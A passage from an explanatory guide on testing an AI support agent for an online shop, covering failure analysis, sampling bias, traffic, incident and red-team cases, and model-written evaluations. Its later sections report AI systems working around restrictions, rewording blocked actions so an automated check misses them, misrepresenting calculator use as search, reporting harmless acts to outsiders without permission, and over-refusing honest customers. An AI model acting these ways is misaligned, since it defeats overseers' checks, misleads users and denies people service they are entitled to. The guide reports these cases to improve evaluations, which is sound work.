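| GAIA (research questions) | 74% | 55% | 58% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 91% | 64% | 88% |

The single pass missed more than a third of the experts' failure modes, so a team shouldn't rely on one request to "summarise the failures". Working in batches was clearly better but still missed between 9% and 26% of them. On GAIA, the categories from the batched method covered the experts' explanation for only 58% of individual failures.

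The program also found 17 categories that were missing from the experts' lists. In one, the agent announced a new plan and then carried on as before. Two graduate students reviewed all 17 and considered them real patterns, but agreed that only 14 were connected with failure. So a model can find kinds of failure that people miss.

Another model, GPT-5, decided whether the program's categories matched the experts'. The two students checked 100 of its decisions. When both disagreed with GPT-5, they usually thought it had been too strict, which suggests that the true coverage is somewhat higher. However, every stage of AutoTraceGT relies on language models, which may share blind spots. Lu and colleagues advise treating its categories as hypotheses for people to review.

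Models do better when the categories already exist. Pitre and colleagues had three people annotate each of 200 failed discussions and settled their disagreements. They scored the automatic labels against the settled annotations using F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and is 1 for a perfect match. The automatic labels scored 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on detailed ones.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports similar results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Initial agreement on the labels was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases could fit more than one category. Reported agreement between a person and a model on the names of failures was 0.72 for examples from published research and 0.81 for examples from GitHub.

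Agreement between two models is weaker evidence because both could be making the same mistakes, as LLM judges can. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report that two models labelling the same transcripts agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

How well a model can label text also depends on the question. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) used models to label instruction files for coding agents, which differ from the shop's conversations. Models were best suited to labels with evidence someone could check, such as whether a file imports a certain piece of code, and least suited to labels that depended on what the writer intended. At the shop, a model can probably find every conversation in which the agent issued a refund before verifying the customer's identity. It is less reliable at deciding whether a customer gave up in frustration.

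Models can also group problems in unhelpful ways. *AI Evals* warns that a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although they need different fixes. Under the guide's advice, a model can propose groups and suggest labels for new transcripts once a person has read 30 to 50, but people should do the first reading, approve the final categories and supply the labels used to test an LLM judge.

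The saving is large even with these restrictions. Lu and colleagues estimate that a complete analysis with a small model cost between $0.74 and $1.91. The cheapest analysis covered 90 transcripts in three batches of 30. Paying a person to do the same work would have cost about $300, at their assumed eight minutes per transcript and $25 an hour.

*Transect* points out that evaluators make many choices when they use a model to classify behaviour, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Because the analysis takes little effort, a team could keep changing the question until the failures looked harmless. It can guard against this by fixing the categories, the model and its instructions before the analysis, and by linking every label to the passage that supports it. To estimate what the model misses, someone can read a random sample of the transcripts in which it found no problem. If all 30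 transcripts in a sample are clean, the model has probably missed problems in fewer than 10% of the transcripts it marked as clean.

### A design for the support agent

Suppose the shop's team can spend four hours reading after each run, at eight minutes per transcript. The team can then read 30 failed transcripts. It expects 15% of cases to fail, slightly more than in its last comparison, so 200 cases will fill the four hours.

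If the old and new versions disagree on 15% of cases, 200 cases are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7.5 points. The team wants to detect a 5-point difference, which takes about 460 cases, so it adds 260 cases that it scores but does not routinely read.

| | Read part | Unread part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 260 | 460 |
| Expected failures | 30 | 39 | 69 |
| Hours needed to read them | 4 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
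| Minimum detectable difference | 7.5 points | 6.6 points | 5 points |

The team assigns cases to the two parts at random, keeping variants of the same case together. After the first run, it reads all the failures in the read part. There may easily be 25 or 35 failures instead of 30, and if there are too many to read, the team reads a random 30. Reading 30 gives it a 96% chance of seeing a failure mode that causes 10% of failures, and a 79% chance of seeing one that causes 5%.

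Reading failures takes less time in later runs, because the team has already read many of them. If a new version is about as good as the old one, roughly 30 of the 200 results will change and about 15 cases will newly fail. Reading those 15 takes two hours. The other two hours are enough to read about ten passing cases and five of the older failures.

After several rounds of changes, the team compares how much each part has improved. Chance alone can make the two improvements differ, and the 95% margin is about

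1.96 × √(0.15/200 + 0.15/260) = 7 points

If the pass rate has risen by 10 points on the read part and 2 on the unread part, overfitting is a likely explanation. If it has risen by 6 and 2, the gap could easily be chance. A team that suspects overfitting should judge by the unread part alone until it has replaced the read cases, and in the meantime it can detect only differences of 6.6 points or more.

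Repairs can produce the same warning sign. If readers correct six unfair graders in the read part, its pass rate could rise by 3 points even though the agent hasn't changed. Ng advises applying any label correction to every part of the data. When the shop's team finds a fault, it should use code or a model to search the unread part for the same fault, then run both versions again on the repaired cases.

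The division between read and unread cases has to change as the agent improves. When 40% of cases fail early on, 75 cases produce enough failures for four hours of reading. Once only 5% fail, 200 cases produce about ten failures, which is very few by Ng's standard. The team would then do better to move some unread cases into the read part and replace them with new ones, preferably harder. It could read the failures from all 460 cases in about three hours, but that would leave no unread part to reveal overfitting.

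## Incidents, user traffic and past attacks as sources of cases

When the team adds or replaces cases, it can sample conversations that customers sent (traffic cases), reconstruct failures that occurred in service (incident cases), or reuse inputs that testers wrote to provoke a failure (red-team probes). For some verdicts, the choice of source matters more than the number of cases, an argument that comes from survey statistics. For others, the team needs an unrepresentative set.

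### Why the mix can matter more than the number

A measured failure rate can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error arises because chance decides which cases end up in the set. Bias arises because the set contains the wrong kinds of case. The two combine as follows:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Adding more cases of the same kind reduces the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged. Once the bias is much larger than the standard error, extra cases barely reduce the total error.

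Suppose the shop's agent fails 10% of real requests. The developers write 1,000 cases, and the agent fails only 4% of them because they are clearer than real customers' requests. The table compares this set with random samples of traffic, in percentage points.

| Set | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrepresentative cases | 6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 unrepresentative cases | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
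| 100 traffic cases | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 traffic cases | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

An estimate of the failure rate from 25 traffic cases is as accurate as one from the developers' 1,000 cases. The larger set is more misleading, because its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 5%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The estimate from a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was only about 4 points off. In April, the Facebook survey was no more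 accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Bradley and colleagues use a formula that shows how a large sample can be so inaccurate:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures. The term *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. It is close to zero in a random sample.

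Suppose the shop's team picks 1,000 of the million conversations its agent handled last year. With a failure rate of 10%, *σ* is 0.3 and the square root is about 31.6, so a correlation of only −0.006 produces an error of 6 points. The correlation is tiny because the team leaves out almost every conversation. A correlation of this size means that a failed conversation was a little over a third as likely to be in the set as a successful one. That could easily happen if the team preferred conversations that were easy to understand.

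The team needs an outside measurement, like the official vaccine counts, to discover the bias, because studying the set itself can't reveal it. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes this point about collections of test images. The shop's team can grade a random sample of real conversations and compare the failure rate with the set's. With 200 conversations, it would detect the example's 6-point gap about three times in four.

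### Where the argument is weaker

If the team only wants to know which version is better, the bias may cancel out. When a set makes both versions look 6 points better than they are, the difference between their scores is still correct. Some evidence supports this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and concludes that scores on it do not transfer reliably to other sets but that the ranking of models largely does. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that the mix of test data affected rankings less than scores.

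The mix of questions can still change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions from a large pool, in four different mixes, and tested 15 models on them. A typical model's score varied between mixes by 3.4 points in English and 5 points in Korean. The overall ranking mostly held, but 29.5% of the pairs of models swapped places between science questions and questions about art and sports. The top model on a selection of questions suited to a legal chatbot also differed from the top model on a general selection.

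Bias does not cancel when a change helps one kind of request and harms another. Suppose a new version's pass rate is 10 points higher on refund requests and 5 points lower on cancellations. If 80% of the set is refunds and 20% is cancellations, the new version appears to be 7 points better. If 30% of real requests are refunds and 70% are cancellations, it is half a point worse. The vaccine surveys also show that bias can change over time. Their errors grew from a few points in January to as much as 17 in May, so their estimates of both the level of vaccination and its increase were wrong.

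The argument does not apply to rare, severe failures. If a request that makes the agent reveal a customer's address occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 460 has less than a 5% chance of containing one. Testing situations in which a leak is likely is far more efficient, but it does not measure how often leaks occur in ordinary use.

A team therefore needs several sources, because each answers a different question.

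| | Traffic cases | Incident cases | Red-team probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | How often ordinary requests succeed | Whether known failures still occur | Whether known attacks still work |
| Main bias | Few rare events; no data from some users | Only failures that someone noticed and reported | Only attacks that testers thought of |
| How they age | Customers ask for different things | Repairs make the cases easy | Attackers change their methods |

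### What replayed traffic can predict

OpenAI has used traffic cases to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results or producing hateful content. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks real conversations with the new model to show how accurate the forecasts were.

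The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

One study compared user traffic with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave and so resemble incident cases. Each was used to predict whether a fault would become more or less common in the next model. For the 13 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from traffic were correct for 12 (92%) and predictions from challenging prompts were correct for 7 (54%).

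Thirteen predictions is a small sample, and they are not independent because they come from only three releases. On five of them, traffic was right and challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. That difference is significant under the mid-p McNemar test but not under the exact one. Also, no one can know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 predictions that both methods made, traffic was right on 20 and challenging prompts on 16, a narrower lead.

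Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts in the main comparison concerned extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so they predicted no change each time, but the rate of these failures in real use changed by a factor of at least 2.5 with every release. Cases that every version passes can't show which version is better, even when the fault they test for is becoming more common.

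OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the simulation's forecasts of exact rates were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no evidence that simulation was more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which favoured that assumption, but simulation did better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying traffic is therefore probably more useful before a big change, such as a new model, than before a small edit to the instructions.

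The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. The largest errors remained even though the requests now matched the real ones exactly, so those errors came mainly from differences between the test and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A representative set can still give the wrong answer if the agent runs under unrealistic conditions.

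Replayed traffic can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for. An automated review of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers ran the review after the release and the finding concerns a single, fairly common fault.

### Tools, rare harms and changing customers

Replaying a conversation is harder when the system uses tools, because the data may have changed since. If the shop replays last month's refund request, the order database will show that the customer has already received the money. The team also can't let an untested version issue refunds in the live system.

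Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then compared simulated sessions with real ones, and at first labeled the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

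The shop's problem is simpler, because a saved copy of the customer's order record from that day would be enough for many cases. If the team simulates the tools instead, it has to keep their responses consistent. *Screen Before You Serve* notes that a record the agent looks up twice should not change unless something has happened in between.

The recorded customer was also replying to the old agent, so if version B asks for an order number that version A never requested, the recording contains no answer. OpenAI avoids this by testing only the next reply, and in early experiments its researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. Testing only the next reply works less well for an agent that has to complete a refund in several steps. For such an agent, the team can check each step separately or use a simulated customer.

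OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more risky conversations and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the shop's conversations because they involve personal data. The team tests 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations and finds 20 leaks, all in the flagged ones. The leak rate among flagged conversations is 4%, so the estimated overall rate is 1% × 4%, or 0.04%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten flagged conversations and probably no leaks.

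However, the estimate depends on the classifier. Unflagged conversations make up 99% of the total, and by the rule of three, finding no leaks in 500 of them rules out only a leak rate above 0.6% in that group. The true overall rate could therefore be about 15 times the estimate.

Traffic cases also go out of date. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to its instructions during those periods. The researchers suggest that recent conversations may give better forecasts than a sample from a longer period, although a longer period covers more seasonal variation, such as the return of Christmas presents to a shop.

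People may also ask a more capable agent to do different things. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests did not include the longer, more complex tasks on which the model had improved.

### Using other people's conversations

A team that hasn't launched its product has no traffic, and outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public data could serve instead. The data came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their conversations without identifying details. Five newer OpenAI models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the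 failure rates with those in recent ChatGPT traffic.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations two to three years old. In Williams and colleagues' comparison across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic.

Predictions based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for other faults. The mix of conversations may explain this, since about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The work of a support agent that uses tools is more like the tasks WildChat lacks.

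The study also gives mixed evidence on whether rankings stay the same when the cases change. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat messages. For 11 of the models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which uses invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. But for individual faults, the WildChat results identified the better of two GPT-5 models only 64% of the time. Broad differences between models therefore carried over more reliably than small differences on a particular fault. Sheahan and Carroll also caution that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, in which case the close agreement is weak evidence about severe ones.

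### Whose conversations a team can use

Privacy rules limit which conversations can enter a set, so even a random sample may not represent every user. In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects to the models directly, as well as conversations with attached files, which they left out for technical reasons. They therefore present their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

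The shop will have similar gaps. Customers who refuse permission may ask about more sensitive matters, and the team can't check this by reading the conversations it has. The team may be able to compare those conversations with totals for all customers, such as the share of refund requests, and give under-represented topics more weight. That helps only if the included and excluded customers on each topic are otherwise similar. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by age, sex, education and race, among other things, and its estimate was still off by 14 points.

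Removing personal details can damage a case. If the team deletes a customer's name and postcode, the agent can't verify the customer's identity, and the case fails for the wrong reason. Invented details work better, provided the test database contains the same ones. They also need to preserve anything that contributed to the original failure. If the agent confused two customers because their names were similar, the invented names need to be similar too.

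A traffic set also needs rules about who may read it and how long the team may keep it. If the shop has to delete a customer's data, a set that was meant to stay fixed may lose a case. The team should then recalculate earlier versions' scores without that case, or a score change caused by the deletion could look like a change in the agent.

### Failures that people noticed

Incident cases can cover problems that an existing set misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes worked around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this. The company paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

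OpenAI gives no figures for that improvement. It also changed the model's training and added monitoring before it restored access, so its account doesn't show how much the new evaluations contributed. The old evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods, and adding more short tasks would probably not have revealed what happens over hours or days. Oh similarly found that adding more tasks to a benchmark did not make its verdicts less fragile.

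A smaller team can find incidents in its bug tracker and support queue, as Anthropic advises, and start with the failures that affect users most. To turn a complaint into a case, the team has to restore the data the agent saw, decide what the agent should have done, and check that the same version can fail again. That check needs more than one run. OpenAI notes that its replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the agent fails 30% of the time, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. If all ten pass, the reconstruction may lack whatever caused the problem.

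Anthropic argues in its guide that cases from user reports make a set reflect actual usage. The cases do come from real use, but their proportions may be very different from those of the problems users have because, as Anthropic also warns, user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. Suppose the agent refunds 100 customers too little and gives another 100 the wrong delivery date. If 60% of the first group complain and only 5% of the second, the support queue will contain 60 complaints about refunds and five about dates, even though the two failures are equally common.

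Some failures produce no complaints. A customer may believe the agent when it wrongly says a refund is impossible, and a customer whose address the agent gave to a stranger may never find out.

Incident cases are also unsuitable for deciding which version is better overall. Suppose version A is in use and version B hasn't served any customers yet. Each fails 10% of conversations, but B fails only half of the requests that A fails. If the team collects 40 requests that A fails every time, B will pass about 20 of them and appear far better, although the two are equally good. The set leaves out the requests that B fails and A passes, because B has had no incidents to collect. Incident cases can show that B has fixed some of A's problems, but the team needs traffic cases to find out whether B has introduced as many new ones.

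The score on an incident set can quickly come to understate how often a model fails, because developers fix the failures the set contains. For example, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 failed none. In real use, however, the rate of such failures fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

### Attacks that no longer work

For the shop, a red-team probe might be a message from someone pretending to be another customer, or a claim that a manager has already approved a refund. The team keeps a regression set of every probe that has ever worked and reruns it on each new version. People can share an attack that works, and others can repeat it without much skill, so the team needs to know if a new model or a rewritten instruction has made an old attack effective again.

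Probes need more trials than ordinary cases because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 2% of the time, the agent will pass a single trial 98% of the time, but someone who tries the attack 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Blocking old attacks is weak evidence that an agent will block new ones. Suppose the team repairs its agent until it blocks all 300 of its probes. The team can't use the rule of three to conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, because the rule requires a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. The 300 probes are attacks that testers have already found, and the developers have adjusted the agent to block them, so it would score 100% on this set however many unknown methods still worked against it.

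Attackers also react to defences. If one kind of deception stops working on the agent, they will try another, while ordinary customers will keep asking for refunds in the same way. OpenAI saw its own model do something similar. When an automated check blocked an action, the model changed the action's form so that the check no longer recognised it. A test with only the original form would have suggested that the safeguard worked.

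The team can get somewhat better evidence by holding back a whole type of attack. For example, if developers never see the probes with false claims of authority, those probes can test whether the defences work beyond the examples the developers used. Rewording a known attack is a weaker test, since the variants are near-duplicates. But someone on the team has already thought of any type that is held back, so new testers still need to attack the agent before an important release. The number of hours they need to find a successful attack is more useful than the pass rate on old probes. The team can then add the attacks they find to the regression set.

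### Cases where the agent should not act

The cases drawn from each source must include some in which the behaviour under test would be wrong. Anthropic learned this when it built evaluations for web search in Claude.ai. If every case requires a search, the easiest way for a model to score well is to search every time. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, and questions the model should answer from its own knowledge, such as who founded Apple. It revised the instructions and the evaluation many times before finding the right balance.

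Complaints are especially one-sided. A customer who is refused a valid refund will often complain, but few people report receiving money they weren't entitled to. If the shop builds its refund cases only from complaints, developers will make the agent more and more generous. For each refund the agent wrongly refused, the team should add a similar request that the agent ought to refuse, such as one made after the return period has ended.

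An agent that refuses every request passes every red-team probe. To catch excessive refusals, the team also needs harmless requests that resemble the probes, such as a customer asking which address the shop has for their own order. Even a small rate of wrong refusals can affect many people. If ten of 100,000 conversations a month are attacks and a new safeguard wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it will turn away about 1,000 honest customers a month.

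Random traffic contains both kinds of request, but sometimes in very unequal numbers. If 2% of conversations involve a refund the agent should refuse, a sample of 200 will include about four. The team can add more of these cases to measure this behaviour, but it should leave them out of the overall traffic score or reduce their weight.

The two pass rates should also be reported side by side, because their average can hide a large gap between them. On a balanced set, an agent that approves every refund passes half the cases, as does one that refuses every refund.

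### Why each source needs its own score

*Screen Before You Serve* advises developers to record the composition of their test scenarios and to keep runs that imitate the real mix of requests separate from runs that target particular problems. The following results for two later versions of the shop's agent, C and D, show why.

| | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (200 cases) | 180 passes (90%) | 170 passes (85%) |
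| Incidents (60 cases) | 30 passes (50%) | 51 passes (85%) |
| Red-team probes (40 cases) | 38 passes (95%) | 36 passes (90%) |
| All 300 cases | 83% | 86% |

Version D has the better overall score because it fixes many old incidents, but it does worse on ordinary requests and known attacks. The overall score doesn't estimate anything that customers experience, because the proportions of the three sources depend only on how many cases the team happened to collect from each. The team could also raise D's score from 86% to 89% without changing the agent, by adding 100 easy probes that D passes.

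With separate scores, the team can apply a different rule to each source. It can use the traffic score to estimate the pass rate and compare versions. D's 5-point drop on traffic may be due to chance, and a paired test would show how strong the evidence is. For repaired incidents, the team can rerun any case that fails and block the release if it fails again. For attacks that could expose personal data, it can run many trials and block the release if any attack succeeds.

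The right number of cases also depends on the source. For user traffic, it depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. For incidents, it depends on how many distinct failures the team knows about, since ten versions of the same complaint add little coverage. For probes, the number of different methods matters more than the number of messages.

### When to retire a case

A case that always passes still belongs in the regression set, although the team might run it only before releases if it is expensive. Better reasons to retire a case are that:

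- the shop's policy has changed, so the expected answer is now wrong
- the agent no longer offers the feature
- the case is faulty and nobody can repair it
- the answer has appeared in the agent's instructions or training data
- another case tests the same thing at least as well.

In the first situation, the team can often correct the expected answer and keep the case. It should then give the case a new version number, since results from before and after the correction are not comparable.

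The decision to retire a case should not depend on whether the new version passes it. If version B passes 180 of 200 cases and the team retires ten of the 20 it failed, the pass rate rises from 90% to about 95% although the agent is no better. The team can avoid this by reviewing cases between releases, applying the same standard to passes and failures, and recording the reason for each removal. It should also keep the retired cases on file, because a discontinued feature may return.

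Traffic cases need a different rule, because a conversation can become unrepresentative as customers change. The team can replace the sample regularly, for example every three months, and add old cases to the regression set if they cover something important. Before it switches, it should run the current version on both samples. Suppose that version passes 90% of the 200 old cases and 86% of 200 new ones. The lower score doesn't mean the agent has become worse, because the same version was run on both samples. Customers may be sending harder requests, but the difference could also be chance, since its 95% margin of error is more than 6 points with samples of this size. When the team runs later versions on the new sample, it should compare their scores with the 86%, not the old 90%.

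## Test cases written by models

Instead of waiting for new conversations, the shop's team can ask a language model to write test cases. The model may do all or part of the work, and the risks depend on which parts it does.

| Practice | Example at the shop | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Writing whole cases | The model invents a customer, an order, a request and the correct outcome | Any part of the case may be unrealistic or wrong |
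| Varying real cases | The model rewrites a real refund request with a different product or an angrier customer | The new version tests nothing new, or the old expected answer no longer fits |
| Writing expected answers | The team supplies real requests and the model decides what the agent should do | The agent fails a case although it did the right thing |
| Playing the user | The team describes a customer and the model conducts the conversation | The simulated customer doesn't behave like a real one |

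When a model plays the customer, only the description of the customer stays fixed. Two versions of the agent may receive different messages from the same customer, because the model responds to what the agent says. This adds noise to a paired comparison, so the team needs more trials than it would with fixed messages.

### From lists of questions to simulated conversations

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models generate 154 datasets to test for behaviour such as seeking power or repeating back a user's opinions (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*). Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

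One group of datasets, on risks from advanced AI, contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. People wrote about a third of the questions. For the rest, the researchers gave a model a description of the behaviour and a few examples, and had it write one question at a time. They then used a separate request to have a model judge which answer showed the behaviour, and crowd workers checked a sample of the results.

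*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a critique that began in a 2024 research programme, compared questions written by people with questions written by models in the same 16 categories. Claude 3 Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

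The gap shows that the two kinds of question measure different things, but it doesn't show which kind is better. The critique found faults in both, and an LLM judge gave the model-written questions a higher average score (8.1 out of 10, against 7.2 for the others).

These questions also test only what a model says about itself. Later tools create a situation and record what the model does. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes one such tool. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" that outlines a scenario. An auditor model plays the user, invents the responses of any tools the tested model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. The first release included 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models.

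Petri searches for problems, while a related tool described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a particular problem occurs across many scenarios. The researcher describes one behaviour, and models write the scenarios, conduct the conversations and score them. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour.

In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover coincided with the release of Petri 3.0, which works with Bloom. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, a new component, Dish, tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

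### The case for generating cases

*AI Evals* recommends synthetic cases for a product that has no traffic yet, and later for known failures that rarely appear in real data. For example, a shop might get two complaints a year about a courier reporting the same parcel as both lost and delivered, but a model can write 20 such complaints right away.

Models also generate test cases quickly. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to create tests for four behaviours and run them on 16 models. Anthropic reports that one experiment took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri.

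Rudd and colleagues add that synthetic data can avoid the legal and privacy problems of using real conversations. *AI Evals*, however, treats synthetic data as the last resort when real conversations are sensitive. It recommends first looking for customers who agree to share some conversations, then working with experts who are allowed to read the sensitive conversations, then trying to remove the personal details.

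A generated set can also vary one factor at a time, which rarely happens in real traffic. Anthropic used Petri to study when models report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The tested models worked as agents in fictional organisations and found evidence of misconduct in the files. Researchers varied how independently the agent worked, whether the organisation's leaders were involved, and whether anything harmful had happened at all. In one version, a company discharged clean water into the ocean, and its documents described this as safe but included instructions for staff to keep it quiet. Models sometimes reported such harmless acts, though less often than real wrongdoing, which suggests that they were responding partly to the story's resemblance to familiar accounts of wrongdoing.

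The shop's team could send the same refund request from a calm customer and an angry one. It should write both messages in advance, because Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's automatic generation may change more than one detail.

Despite these advantages, the pass rate doesn't estimate how well the agent will do in real use, because the model chose the mix of requests.

### Six ways a generated set can mislead

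Generated cases have six common weaknesses. Most of these weaknesses affect both the pass rate and the ranking of systems, and adding more cases from the same generator rarely helps.

| Weakness | Effect on the pass rate | Effect on the ranking | Do more cases from the same generator help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing topics | Too high or too low | Wrong if systems differ on those topics | Little |
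| Near-duplicates | Less precise than it looks | Chance is more likely to decide it | Only if they use new scenarios |
| Wrong expected answers | Usually too low | Wrong if one system shares the generator's mistakes | No |
| Easy cases | Too high | Gaps shrink and may reverse | No |
| Preference for related models | Too high for those models | Favours those models | No |
| Recognisable tests | Often too good | Wrong if some models notice more often | No |

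### Missing topics

If the team asks a model for 100 complaints to an online shop, it may get dozens about late parcels and none from a customer with two accounts. *AI Evals* warns that such open requests produce generic, repetitive cases. Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on an idea that a person has supplied.

When the critics regenerated the model-written questions with a newer model, they reduced the gap between responses to those questions and responses to the human-written ones to 2 or 3 percentage points. They got it that low only after extracting the topics of the human-written questions and telling the model to write about them, so differences in topic probably explain part of the original gap.

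The choice of generator also changes what a set contains. Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write questions that would test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A team can use two generators to widen the range of cases, but both may miss the same kinds. According to *AI Evals*, synthetic data is least reliable for specialised documents, languages with little written material, high-stakes fields such as medicine, and groups of users that models tend to misrepresent.

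### One idea in many versions

Bloom has a setting for how varied its cases should be. At 0.2, a set of 50 cases has only ten separate scenarios, each in five versions. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, those 50 cases give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Expanding the same ten scenarios to 500 cases would raise this only to about 20, whereas 50 separate scenarios would give the full 50.

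The five versions of a scenario often produce similar results. Gupta and colleagues found that results varied little between versions when a scenario usually triggered the behaviour or usually didn't. Results varied much only for scenarios with middling scores.

Repetition makes the result depend heavily on a few scenarios, though it doesn't consistently raise or lower the pass rate. If two of the ten scenarios happen to suit version B, B may appear to win by a wide margin.

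### Wrong expected answers

A model that writes the expected answers may misunderstand the shop's policy. Suppose it gets the expected answer wrong in 20 of 200 cases. Agent X handles 95% of the other 180 correctly and never makes the model's mistake, so it passes 171 cases, or 85.5%. Agent Y handles only 90% of the 180 correctly but repeats the model's mistake on 15 of the 20 faulty cases, so it passes 177, or 88.5%, and appears to be the better agent.

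*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) shows how much checking generated cases can require. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities in a passage. The instructions for the original human writers didn't work well for the model, so the researchers wrote new ones and added automatic filters. In the final samples of about 100 questions each, 73% for CondaQA and 89% for DROP met the original guidelines.

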